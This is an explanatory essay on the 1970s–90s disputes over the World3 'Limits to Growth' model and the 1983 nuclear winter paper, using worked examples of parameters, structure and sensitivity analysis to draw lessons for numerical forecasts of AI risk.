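# What the Limits to Growth and Nuclear Winter Modeling Disputes Teach About AI Risk

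## The two models and why they are compared with AI forecasts

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book, and a 1983 paper on nuclear winter in *Science* are two of the best-known attempts to model a possible global catastrophe on a computer. The book relied on World3, a model that traced population, industry, farming, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100, and many of its runs ended in collapse. The paper, known as TTAPS after its authors' initials, calculated how far smoke from burning cities would cool the land after a nuclear war. Critics attacked both works and their authors defended them. Later researchers revisited the first question with fifty years of data and the second with modern climate models. Since at least 2013, people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence have also discussed these cases, because AI forecasters face a similar difficulty in attaching numbers to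 a disaster that nobody has seen and nobody would cause as a test.

### The two warnings

The Club of Rome commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. The historian Paul Edwards (2000), in *The World in a Machine*, describes the club as a small international group of businessmen, scientists and politicians around the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei. The club wanted to model the world's interlocking problems, but the Volkswagen Foundation rejected its first proposal as too vague. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had built some of the first large digital computers, attended a club meeting in June 1970 and had a rough world model running within weeks. He published the result, World2, in 1971. With Forrester's method, the club won the foundation's funding for an 18-month project at MIT, where his former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built World3. Meadows wrote the book with Donella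 Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. It presented 12 of the model's scenarios, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dire Warning*, and Edwards puts its sales at over seven million copies. Its central warning was that if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years.

The nuclear winter paper began with Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist at a Los Angeles research firm. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, Turco read a study by John Birks and Paul Crutzen of how a nuclear war would dim sunlight at the ground, and realized that the dimming could also cause severe cooling. He coined the phrase "nuclear winter" and worked out the calculation with the astronomer Carl Sagan and three scientists from NASA's Ames Research Center, Toon, Ackerman and Pollack. They feared that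 firestorms would lift soot into the stratosphere, where it would block the sun and ruin harvests around the world. Sagan, already a television celebrity, publicized the idea before the paper appeared. In the Sunday supplement *Parade*, he warned of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species" (quoted in Beard and Bronson, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, 2023). Soon after the paper came out, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting the world's nuclear weapons to fewer than 1,000.

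No one could test either warning by experiment. There is only one Earth, World3's collapse lay decades ahead, and only a nuclear war would fully test a nuclear winter calculation. Edwards quotes an American study group of 1970 that valued climate models as a substitute for experiments "impossible to conduct on the actual system." Parts of such models can be tested. Climate modelers check theirs against the seasonal cycle, and anyone can compare World3's population curve with census figures. But the parts that mattered most, the turn from growth to collapse and the behavior of as much smoke as a nuclear war would produce, had no precedent on record. The nuclear question is still unsettled. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) notes that the US National Academies published a study in 2025, their first comprehensive one since 1985, and that a United Nations panel is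 due to report in 2027.

Beard and Bronson conclude that some speculation and modeling is unavoidable, since waiting to observe a global disaster is too dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), a paper on dangers from powerful AI with misaligned goals, argues that getting even indirect evidence about such risks usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. Climate scientists, by contrast, can improve their estimates of the smoke a nuclear war would produce without making war more likely.

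### Parameters, structure and tests

A small invented example can introduce the terms central to these disputes. A town digs gravel from a pit that holds 1,000 tons. It uses 10 tons in the first year, and its use grows by 5% a year. Total use after n years is 200 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) tons, so the pit runs out in year 37.

The 1,000 tons, the 10 tons and the 5% are parameters, the numbers a modeler puts in. The model also assumes that use keeps growing at the same rate however little gravel remains. This is a structural assumption, a rule about what affects what. Suppose instead that gravel becomes expensive once half of it is gone, in year 26, and builders switch to crushed concrete, so that gravel use falls by 10% each year from then on. The total dug then never rises above about 816 tons, and the pit never runs out, although the three parameters are unchanged.

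Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its outputs change. If use grows by 3% a year, the first version of the pit lasts until year 47, and if it grows by 7%, until year 31. Doubling the gravel to 2,000 tons postpones the end only to year 50, because exponential growth in use means the second thousand tons is used up much faster than the first. An analyst who tried a hundred combinations like these would report a range of dates but would never learn that, under another plausible rule, the gravel never runs out.

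Real models contain far more numbers and structural choices. For *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), Brian Hayes translated World3 line by line into a modern programming language and counted more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. He also found structural choices that few readers would think to question, such as whether to add or multiply the four influences on life expectancy. Forrester's models tended to behave the same way when he changed most parameters, even by several orders of magnitude. Edwards reports that Forrester took this as a sign that complex systems resist most policies. The gravel pit example suggests a less comfortable explanation, that the models' structure had already determined the outcome.

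A scenario describes what follows if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast is what the modeler expects to happen. "If use grows by 5% a year and nobody changes their habits, the pit will be empty in year 37" is a scenario, and its arithmetic holds whatever the town does. Anyone who drops the "if" clause is making a forecast, which can turn out to be wrong because it also claims that the assumptions will hold.

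To run a backcast, the modeler starts the model in the past and compares its output with what happened. If the town has 20 years of records and use did grow by 5% a year, the gravel model will match them perfectly. So will the version with crushed concrete, since the two are identical until year 26. The match is therefore good evidence about the growth rate but not about whether the gravel runs out. It is even weaker evidence if the modeler chose the numbers to fit those same records. The MIT group did something close to that when it started runs in 1900 and adjusted parameters until the results roughly followed the historical trends. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) relays Vipul Naik's general point that models often produce mild predictions about the near future and bold ones about the far future, so early success is weak evidence for the bold ones. Predictions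 that became more accurate over time would be stronger evidence.

### Who set them beside AI

One of the comparisons with AI also began in that exchange of emails. Luke Muehlhauser then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the long-term risks of AI. He wanted to answer the objection that, even if powerful AI is likely to arrive later this century, no one could know what to do about it so far ahead. He proposed looking at earlier attempts to plan across decades. *The Limits to Growth* was among the first he named, because people often depicted it as a failed prophecy of doom while some academics thought its failures were exaggerated. Jonah Sinick took on the research.

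Sinick judged the book harshly before he read it. None of the four authors was older than about 31, two had not finished their doctorates, and they seemed to have overlooked substitution, in which buyers turn to other materials when one becomes scarce and expensive. He thought the project had been doomed from the start, and he counted this against MIRI's forecasting because MIRI's staff were also young and inexperienced. Muehlhauser replied that none of this showed whether the analysis was wrong. About two weeks later, Sinick had read most of the book and changed his mind.

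Sinick's *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* concluded that critics and sympathizers had both misrepresented the book. *The Limits to Growth* made very few strong claims. Its main one was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially, and Sinick read its scenarios as something like thought experiments. The book also discussed substitution at length. It argued that even unlimited resources would not help, because growing use brings growing pollution, the cost of removing pollution becomes enormous as the amount left approaches zero, and enough pollution could itself cause a collapse. Sinick saw a likeness between the book's position and MIRI's. Both were concerned with a threat that had no precedent on its scale and could arrive with little notice, and people who think linearly are poorly placed to foresee exponential growth.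 MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) reported his reversal but cautioned that the project had not yet studied enough cases to draw confident conclusions.

The notes clear the book of carelessness, but they do not show that World3 was right, and Sinick doubted that a good match with the first thirty years of data meant much. Hayes, who also knew the book well, was less forgiving. He found it full of blunt statements about the future despite its disclaimers, citing the sentence about present growth trends continuing unchanged. That sentence describes a scenario, so the wording supports Sinick more than Hayes. But most people expect present trends to continue unless given a reason not to, and the next sentence named "the most probable result." Even the Club of Rome, which commissioned the work, later used the word "forecast" in a headline, *Data check on the world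 model that forecast global collapse* (2021). Sinick also noted that the book made no policy recommendations, but Hayes recalls that Forrester advised a congressional committee to curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth.

The comparison with nuclear winter came a decade later, in *Today's AI Threat*, which Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024. The article responded to a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack thought the comparison to nuclear war was misleading because it evoked the sudden blast of the weapons and the all-or-nothing thinking that had driven the arms race. They proposed nuclear winter as a better model for AI, a disruption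 that spreads through global systems in "uncertain and complex cascades." Their examples from AI were disinformation, political polarization and synthetic media, harms already under way.

This comparison is between kinds of harm and does not depend on how good the 1983 calculation was. It also relies on a later, more qualified picture of nuclear winter than the one first presented to the public. Sagan's *Parade* article, which discussed extinction, could itself be read in all-or-nothing terms.

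Other writers have used the older warnings to defend or discredit the newer ones. Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, places today's "AI doomers" in a serious intellectual tradition that includes *The Limits to Growth*. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) and predicted mass famines that did not happen. Ehrlich had no part in building World3, though people often confuse his predictions with the model's, and Sinick suspected that association with less careful writers had damaged the reputation of *The Limits to Growth*. But Ehrlich and Sagan did organize a conference on nuclear winter and write a book together.

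### Clarifying and distorting

Muehlhauser also asked what effect *The Limits to Growth* had on policy. Sinick was at first not inclined to look into this, and his notes left it for later. It is the more useful question for anyone deciding what to do with a numerical estimate about AI, and it has two parts. The first is whether putting the danger into numbers made the policy debate clearer or worse, and the second is which features of a model determined that.

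Numbers clarify a debate when they expose assumptions, prompt research, or let people compare options. A councillor who doubts that the gravel will run out in year 37 can say what is wrong with the 5% or the rule behind it. The town can send someone to measure the pit. It can also learn that cutting use by a fifth at the start delays the date by only four years, while slowing growth from 5% to 3% delays it by ten. Some of this needs no numbers. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) sets out routes to an AI disaster as fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. It argues that these diagrams are useful even with every parameter blank, because they show what could happen and where the uncertainty lies.

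Numbers distort a debate when they are falsely precise, when they lose their caveats, or when people argue about the model instead of the policy. "Year 37" is falsely precise if growth might be anything from 3% to 7%. The caveat is lost when the local paper prints the date without the "if." The council might also spend a year arguing over whether growth is 5% or 4% without deciding whether to look for a second pit.

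The same model can clarify matters for specialists and mislead newspaper readers. Either effect can occur whether or not the model is correct, since a mistaken calculation can prompt the research that corrects it and a sound one can reach the public without its conditions. Even so, Beard and Bronson give a reason to expect trouble. The public wants precise answers about the size and timing of such risks, and although none exist, that demand has encouraged some researchers to make claims that events did not bear out. AI forecasters face the same demand when they publish a year for the arrival of superhuman programmers or a percentage for the end of humanity.

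## How World3 worked

### From factories to the world

World3 grew out of a method for managing companies. Jay Forrester trained in automatic control, the engineering behind devices such as thermostats, and in 1956 he moved to MIT's school of management, where he applied the idea of feedback to business. Hayes, in American Scientist, gives the example of firms that alternate between waves of hiring and layoffs. Forrester attributed this pattern to overshoot by managers, who reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales. He called his method system dynamics and used it to model first companies and then cities.

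The Club of Rome led Forrester to model the whole world. The club began in April 1968, when thirty people from ten countries met in Rome at Peccei's urging. Forrester sketched his world model on the flight home from the club's 1970 meeting and presented it that summer at a two-week conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. His World2 model had only five main quantities, which the website Laetus in Praesens lists as population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution and the fraction of capital devoted to agriculture. The club offered to sponsor further work, but Forrester preferred to continue independently and wrote the book *World Dynamics*. The project went instead to Meadows, whose team had 17 members from six countries.

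*The Limits to Growth*, the popular book published in March 1972, showed World3 in diagrams and graphs but left the equations to a later technical report. The team published that report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, only in 1974, with the full computer code. The delay was awkward because Meadows, Meadows and colleagues had defended formal models in the book by arguing that everyone relies on some model of the world, usually a mental one, and that a written model has the advantage of leaving every assumption "open to inspection and criticism by all."

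### Stocks, flows and lookup tables

World3 consists of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as population, and a flow is a rate that raises or lowers it, such as births or deaths. The program moves forward from 1900 in small steps of time and updates every stock with the same rule:

new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

The flows in turn depend on the stocks, since a larger population has more births. Because each depends on the other, the program alternates between them, calculating the flows from the current stocks, then the new stocks from those flows, and so on to 2100. Of the roughly 150 equations that Hayes describes in American Scientist, only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The rest link parts of the model to each other, and Hayes found most of the model's complexity in those equations.

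Many of these linking equations use lookup tables, which are short lists of paired numbers that the program interpolates between. Tables are useful where an effect is not proportional to its cause. For example, ten percent more food adds years to life expectancy where people are hungry, but almost nothing where they already eat well.

The team had reasonable data for some tables and very little for others. To estimate how pollution shortens life, they drew several plausible curves and ran the model with each. The overall pattern hardly changed, so they chose one they considered conservative. On that curve, ten times the pollution of the early 1970s has almost no effect on life expectancy, and a hundred times has a large effect. They thought leaving the effect out would be a worse error than guessing its size.

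The equations fall into five sectors:

- **Population** has four age groups. Deaths depend on life expectancy, which the program calculates by multiplying a base figure by separate factors for food, health services, pollution and crowding.
- **Capital** includes industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, and service capital, such as schools and hospitals.
- **Agriculture** covers farmland, its fertility, and inputs such as fertilizer.
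- **Nonrenewable resources** are a single stock that combines coal, oil, iron and everything else that people mine.
- **Pollution** is a single stock of long-lived pollutants such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides.

All quantities are world totals or averages. World3 has no countries, trade, wars or epidemics.

Feedback loops, chains of cause and effect that return to their starting point, connect the sectors. Two of them drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more industrial capital produces more output, part of which becomes new capital. Population and capital would grow exponentially if other loops didn't restrain them. If population outgrows food production, food per person falls and the death rate rises. A food shortage also shifts investment toward farming, which raises harvests but leaves less for industry. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests, and rising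 incomes eventually reduce the number of children people want.

Many of these restraints act late. A newborn takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, some carcinogens take up to 20 years to cause illness, and family size may take a generation or two to adjust to higher incomes. In the program, for example, the effective level of health services closes one-twentieth of the gap between itself and current spending each year, so 20 years after a sudden increase in spending, people have gained only about 63% of the benefit. In a separate study, members of the team calculated that if the world began cutting its use of the pesticide DDT in 1970, the amount in fish would rise for another 11 years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

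### The resource loop

The equations for capital and resources matter more than the others for World3's pattern of collapse. Thissen (1978), in *Investigations into the World3 Model*, studied each group of equations separately and then the model as a whole. He found that the growth and decline produced by the capital and resource equations drove growth and decline in the rest of the model.

The loop starts with the stock of nonrenewable resources, which nothing in the model refills. The amount used each year is the population multiplied by resource use per person, which rises with industrial output per person. In 1970 the average American used about seven times the world average. The team assumed that other countries would follow the American path, with use per person rising steeply and then leveling off.

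As resources run down, miners must turn to poorer deposits. World3 represents this by diverting a growing share of industrial capital to extraction. The standard lookup table in the 1974 book has these values:

| Resources remaining | 60% or more | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital diverted to extraction | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Only the remaining capital produces industrial goods. WorldDynamics, an open-source reimplementation of the model, lists the equation as:

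industrial output = capital × (1 − share diverted) × share of capital in use ÷ capital-output ratio

The capital-output ratio is the amount of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, and its standard value is 3. The share of capital in use falls when workers are scarce, but the example below keeps it at 100%.

If extraction takes 5% of 100 units of capital, output is 100 × 0.95 ÷ 3, or 31.7 units a year. If it takes 50%, output is 100 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or 16.7 units. Capital lasts 14 years on average, so about 7.1 units wear out each year in either case. Replacing them takes 23% of output in the first case and 43% in the second.

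Only part of industry's output is reinvested in industry. In the version of World3 from the software company Wolfram, consumption takes 43% by default. If farms and services take another 30%, 27% is left to invest in industry. With 5% of capital diverted, investment is 8.55 units, and the capital stock grows by 1.4 units that year. With 50% diverted, investment is 4.5 units, and the stock shrinks by 2.6.

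Growth turns into decline when extraction takes about 21% of capital, which happens when roughly 40% of the resources remain. Society can postpone the decline by giving less to farms and services. But once fewer than about 24% of the resources remain, society cannot replace its worn-out capital even if it invests everything that people do not consume.

From then on the decline reinforces itself, because less capital means less output, which leaves less to invest. A shrinking industry uses resources more slowly, but the stock cannot recover and the share of capital diverted to extraction never falls. Farms lose fertilizer and machinery, hospitals lose equipment, and the death rate rises.

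The share of capital needed for extraction can rise quickly after a long period without warning. The team assumed that about 95% of the resources remained in 1970, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grew by 4% a year, a rate chosen here only for illustration, the stock would take 39 years to fall to 60%. Until then, extraction would need 5% of capital. Thirteen years later, the stock would be down to 30% and extraction would need half of capital.

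The numbers in the table affect the date of the decline more than the pattern. Wolfram's version includes an alternative table that applies after a policy change, in which extraction takes only 10% of capital when a fifth of the resources remain and 20% when a tenth remain. With those values, capital in the example would keep growing until about 10% of the resources remained, instead of 40%. At 4% growth in resource use, this postpones the decline by only ten years. A rule that made people use less as resources became scarce could change the pattern.

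### What the runs showed

The standard run keeps all the default assumptions. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, in line with the historical record, while food, services and industrial output per person grow. Resource depletion then causes industrial output to peak and fall, and food production and health services fall with it. Population keeps growing for a while because of the delays, until shortages push the death rate up. This pattern is called overshoot and collapse, a term that *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) traces to ecology. It describes a population that grows beyond the number its environment can sustain, stays there briefly, and then falls faster than it rose.

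The result might have come from assuming too few resources, so the team doubled the initial stock. In the new run, industry grew larger and released more pollution than the environment could absorb. The death rate jumped and food production fell. A few more years of exponential growth also used up the extra resources.

The team then added technologies, starting in 1975, and finally tried limiting growth itself. The main runs were:

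| Assumptions changed | Result |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Collapse from resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Doubled resources and recycling | Collapse from pollution |
| Doubled resources, recycling and pollution controls | Collapse from food shortage |
| Doubled resources, recycling, pollution controls and doubled crop yields | Collapse from pollution |
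| Doubled resources, recycling, pollution controls and perfect birth control | Collapse from food shortage, about 20 years later than without birth control |
| All of these technologies together | Collapse from soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution |
| Constant population, no new technology | Collapse from resource depletion |
| Constant population and capital, no new technology | No sudden collapse, but a decline as resources run short |
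| Constant population and capital, with new technology and spending priorities | Stable to 2100 |

The team considered some of these technological assumptions unrealistically optimistic. They assumed, for example, that recycling would cut the new resources needed per unit of industrial output to a quarter of the 1970 amount. "Perfect" birth control meant only that people had no more children than they wanted, and in the model they still wanted enough children for the population to grow.

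In the stable run, births equaled deaths from 1975, and from 1990 industry invested only enough to replace worn-out capital. People spent more on services and food and less on manufactured goods, farmers protected the soil, and machines lasted longer. Average income settled at about $1,800 a year, three times the world average at the time and about half the American average. Resources still declined, but slowly enough for industry to adapt. Meadows and colleagues described the rule that births must equal deaths as an experimental device, not necessarily a recommendation. When they replaced this rule with perfect birth control and a desired family size of two, the model still reached a stable state, with a larger population and lower incomes.

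Delaying the policies made stability harder to achieve. When the team introduced them in 2000 instead of 1975, food and resource shortages appeared before 2100. During those 25 years, the simulated world used about as many resources as it would have used from 1975 to 2100 if the policies had begun in 1975.

### Why growth overshoots

The last few runs isolate the role of exponential growth. With population held constant, the simulation still ended in collapse because industrial capital kept growing. It also ended in collapse when capital was constant and population grew. Holding both constant prevented the sudden collapse, even without new technology.

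Fixed limits matter because growth soon offsets any single improvement. World3 has no general variable for technology, so the modeler enters each advance by hand as a one-time change in a chosen year. An industry growing by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years. If pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter, total pollution returns to its original level after two doublings, or about 28 years. Total pollution would never rise if technology kept reducing pollution per unit as fast as industry grew, but the technology runs did not include such continuing improvement.

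When growth is fast, delays cause overshoot. Suppose a pollutant causes visible harm 20 years after its release, and releases double every 20 years. By the time people see the harm from the first dangerous year, they are releasing twice as much as in that year. If releases grew by only 0.5% a year, they would be about 10% above the dangerous level after the same 20 years, and correcting the mistake would be much easier. The book compares this to driving, where slow reactions do much more harm at high speed than at low speed.

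World3 also lacks prices, which in a market would push buyers toward substitutes and companies toward new supplies. Meadows and colleagues mention rising resource prices when they explain the standard run, but none of the equations in WorldDynamics calculates a price. The model includes the growing cost of extraction but leaves out most of the ways people would respond to it. At a given level of industrial output, a person in World3 uses as many resources when 30% of the stock remains as when 90% does. Economists soon made the lack of prices one of their main objections.

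### What the authors claimed

Meadows and colleagues called their model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished." They published it anyway because governments were already making decisions with long-term effects and could not wait for a perfect model. They wanted to identify the world system's typical pattern over time, which they called its behavior mode. Growth might level off smoothly, swing above and below a limit, or overshoot and collapse. They compared the task to predicting the path of a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but saying exactly how high it will go or where it will land requires far more information. Predicting the world's population in 1993 to within a few percent would likewise have required a much more complicated model and better data.

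*The Limits to Growth* left the vertical scales off its graphs and kept the time axis vague to discourage readers from looking for dates. After presenting the technology runs, it repeated that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction." It said the real world was unlikely to follow the falling curves, because people would probably change their behavior once a decline began, and World3 did not include those changes. Whatever validity the model had, it said, ended at the point where growth stopped and collapse began. By that criterion, the steep fall, the most famous part of the standard run, deserved the least trust.

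They were much more confident that growth would end. Without a major change in the present system, they wrote, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest." They pointed out that they had chosen optimistic values wherever they were unsure and had left out wars and epidemics, which could end growth sooner. Like Forrester, they argued that the structure of the feedback loops determined the pattern and that different numbers would mostly change its timing.

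The comparison with a ball makes this confidence look better founded than it was. People know a ball will fall because they have seen balls fall, but nobody had seen an industrial world reach its limits. The expectation of overshoot therefore depended on whether World3 included the right feedback loops.

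## The attack on World3 and the defense, 1971 to 1992

Economists began attacking the world models before most of them had seen World3. Forrester printed the equations of World2 in *World Dynamics* in 1971, but the full listing of World3 came out only in 1974. The early critics therefore tested the smaller model and often assumed that the larger one shared its faults. William Nordhaus, a young Yale economist, told the Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans in an interview for *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974) that he was referring mainly to *World Dynamics* because no other model was "generally available." Forrester told Oltmans that several research groups had received a draft of World3 in the spring of 1972.

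Nordhaus began the interview by praising the MIT team for trying to make "explicit and quantitative" a worry that the public had felt only vaguely. They were the first to build a model of the whole world and draw numerical predictions from it. He thought this concreteness was what upset people, and that it also misled them, because the computer gave the predictions a dignity that nobody would grant to a person who announced that everyone would be dead in a hundred years. But because the model was explicit, he could name the assumptions about population, prices and technology that he thought were wrong.

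### Population and the charge of missing data

Nordhaus reviewed Forrester's book in "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data," published in the *Economic Journal* in December 1973. He counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships in World2 and wrote that not one was "drawn from actual data or empirical studies." The chemist Ugo Bardi, who sides with Forrester, disputes this in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018). He says Forrester took the model's constants from real figures but did not fit the equations to data as an economist would.

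Nordhaus's main example was population. In World2, when the material standard of living is at its 1970 level and other influences are normal, births equal 4% of the population each year and deaths 2.8%, so population grows by 1.2%. Lookup tables adjust both rates as conditions change. If the standard of living triples while food per person, crowding and pollution stay the same, births fall to 3% and deaths to about 1.5%. Deaths fall further than births, so population growth rises to about 1.5% a year. Nordhaus plotted Forrester's assumption against figures on births and income for several countries and concluded that Forrester had the relationship backward. He told Oltmans that almost every study had found that population growth declines with affluence.

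Forrester, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in *Policy Sciences* in 1974. They objected that Nordhaus had compared a curve in which only the standard of living changes with data from real countries, where food, crowding and pollution change along with income and also affect births and deaths. When they ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as in the historical data.

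They were right about the comparison. A curve drawn with everything else held constant need not match data in which other things change. But their answer does not justify the assumption. Births and deaths in World2 respond only to the standard of living, food, crowding and pollution. If a higher standard of living speeds up population growth, any slowdown in a full run must come from hunger, more crowding or more pollution. Families in rich countries did not shrink for those reasons. Nordhaus misused his graph, but he had found a real fault. If prosperity itself slows population growth, the slowdown can happen without these hardships, and World2 does not allow for that.

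The fault is much smaller in World3, where rising incomes reduce the number of children people want. The charge about data also applies only in part. The 1974 technical report gives the evidence behind World3's parameters, and Nordhaus's later paper, *Lethal Model 2* (1992), called the model "extremely carefully documented." Some of the evidence was thin, though. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, tried to calculate each parameter's margin of error from that report, but for some parameters the data were so sparse that they had to choose a margin themselves.

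Few economists saw the reply in *Policy Sciences*. Bardi thinks the *Economic Journal* probably refused to print it, but has found no record that Forrester submitted it there.

### Prices

Nordhaus complained that nobody in World2 reacts to scarcity. Prices do not rise, firms do not economize or recycle, and people "just keep going over the cliff." He argued that in a real market, a shortage of one material raises its price and pushes buyers toward more plentiful ones. He limited this claim to things that someone can own, such as coal, ores and oil. Clean air and water would need political action, and the model had no political system either.

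Forrester answered that prices cannot create land or ore and only determine who gets what is left. He said the model already covered the physical side of scarcity, because poorer ores take more capital and labor to extract. He expected that adding prices and finance would make the simulated world less stable, since people manage money no better than they manage other things.

Forrester's answer is a good one for a resource that has no substitute. Nordhaus accepted this in 1992, writing that a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it. For other resources, the answer does not address the objection. When a metal becomes expensive, companies look for new deposits, recycle scrap or switch to another metal, and these responses change how much of the metal the world needs as well as who gets it. World3 also leaves out most of these responses, so the objection applies to both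 models. Some readers who liked the book agreed with the objection. Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* took the book's general thrust seriously, especially on population, but criticized it for underrating substitution and did not find overshoot and collapse persuasive.

### Technical progress

Nordhaus also objected that World2 had no technological progress. Economists had estimated that, over the previous century, the output from a given amount of labor, capital, land and resources had grown by 1.5% to 3% a year. In World2 it did not grow. This criticism surprised Forrester, who had spent his career in science and engineering. He had counted scientific knowledge as part of the capital stock because knowledge helps produce more knowledge, as machines help produce more machines, and it also decays, since each generation has to learn it again. He conceded that he could have explained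 this more fully.

In World2, pollution per person rises with capital per person, and resource use rises with the standard of living. If knowledge is treated as capital, a better smokestack filter would therefore increase pollution. The model could then represent inventions that let people produce more, but not those that let them produce the same amount with fewer resources or less pollution.

Robert Boyd showed in *Science* in 1972 how much depended on this choice. He added technology to World2 as a separate stock and gave it the effects that a technological optimist would expect, including more food and less pollution, and the model no longer produced a collapse. He argued that World2 could not settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists, because each side got back the assumptions it had put in. Forrester had found that changing most of the model's numbers made little difference,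 but Boyd had changed its structure.

Cole and several colleagues at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit made a similar change to World3. Their 1973 book, *Models of doom*, reported runs in which technology improved by a fixed percentage every year. Adding steady progress in the areas where the MIT team had left it out postponed the collapse indefinitely.

*The Limits to Growth*, by contrast, applied each improvement only once. But even continuing progress can be too slow to stop pollution from rising. If industry grows by 5% a year and pollution per unit of output falls by 2% a year, total pollution still doubles in about 24 years. The outcome therefore depends on how fast technology improves and for how long, and no run of World3 can establish either.

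The Meadows team replied in the same volume and traced the disagreement to two views of humanity. In one, human intelligence sets people apart from other species and entitles them to exploit the rest of nature. In the other, people are one species among many and depend on the same web of natural processes. The Meadows team had also argued in their book that new technologies have side effects and that some problems have no technical solution.

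This explains why the two groups chose different assumptions, but not which assumptions are correct. The economist Martin Weitzman offered a similar explanation in a comment printed with Nordhaus's 1992 paper. He wrote that ecologists find a limit to growth in every species they study, while economists look back on a long series of obstacles that substitution and invention overcame.

The Sussex group also ran World2 backward from 1900, and the results bore no resemblance to the real nineteenth century. A sound model can fail the same test, because running it backward can magnify small errors. Suppose a stock loses a tenth of its contents every year. If the modeler's figure for 1900 is wrong by one ton, the error shrinks to about 0.12 tons by 1920 in a forward run, but grows to about eight tons by 1880 in a backward run. A fairer test starts the model in the past and runs it forward.

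### Small changes in the numbers

Forrester and the Meadows team maintained that different numbers would mostly change the timing of the collapse. In 1976 P. Vermeulen and D. de Jongh tested this on World3. They changed one parameter at a time by a small percentage, then changed several of the most influential ones together. Changing three parameters by 10% each in 1975 averted the population collapse. The runs that Heath and colleagues reproduce from the study alter the capital-output ratio, the share of industrial output that people consume, and the average lifetime of industrial capital.

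The earlier example of 100 units of capital helps explain how such small changes could matter. Investment was 8.55 units a year and wear was 7.14, so capital grew by 1.4 units, a small difference between two large flows. Suppose producing a unit of output takes 10% more capital, the share of output people consume rises by a tenth, from 43% to 47.3%, and capital wears out after 12.6 years instead of 14. Investment then falls to 6.5 units and wear rises to 7.9, so capital shrinks by 1.4 units a year.

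If Vermeulen and de Jongh averted the collapse in this way, they did it by ending industrial growth early, much as the book recommended, and their result would support the link between growth and collapse. It still counts against the claim that the pattern hardly depends on the numbers, because probably no one in 1972 knew these three to within 10% for the whole world.

Heath and colleagues later ran World3 a million times with randomly varied parameters. Population differed greatly between runs, with the middle 90% spanning a range of 3.76 billion people in 2030, but more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape. This is compatible with Vermeulen and de Jongh's 1976 result, because they deliberately combined sensitive parameters, whereas random changes often offset each other.

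Heath and colleagues varied only the parameters, so their test could not reveal faults in the structure. They themselves point out that World3 has no separate stock of renewable resources, a structural fault that makes some kind of collapse almost certain. Nordhaus complained that the book's own experiments, such as doubling the resources, also left unchanged the assumptions that made decline inevitable. He was not surprised that every run ended badly when "nothing but dead bunnies have been put in."

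### The table of reserves

Perhaps the best-known charge against the book is that it predicted the world would run out of oil and various metals by dates that have long passed. This charge comes from a table that appears before the model's results. For 19 resources, Meadows and colleagues listed the known reserves and calculated how many years they would last under different assumptions. These are some of the entries:

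| Resource | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, with five times the known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 42 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 |
| Lead | 26 | 21 | 64 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 |

The figures for growing use come from a formula in which s is the number of years the reserves would last at constant use and r is the growth rate of use:

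years = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r

For petroleum, s was 31 years and r was 3.9%, which gives 20 years.

Readers counted from 1972 to turn the column for growing use into a list of dates, with gold running out in 1981 and oil in 1992. The economist Robert Stavins did something similar in another comment on Nordhaus's 1992 paper. He wrote that, by the book's estimates, gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should already be exhausted, and natural gas would follow within eight years.

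That reading is wrong in two ways. Reserves are only the deposits that people have found and can profitably mine, and the table's column for five times the known reserves shows that the team expected more to be found. With five times the known reserves, nothing in the table would have run out before 2001. The table was also separate from World3, which started with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Meadows and colleagues concluded from the table that most important resources would be "extremely costly 100 years from now."

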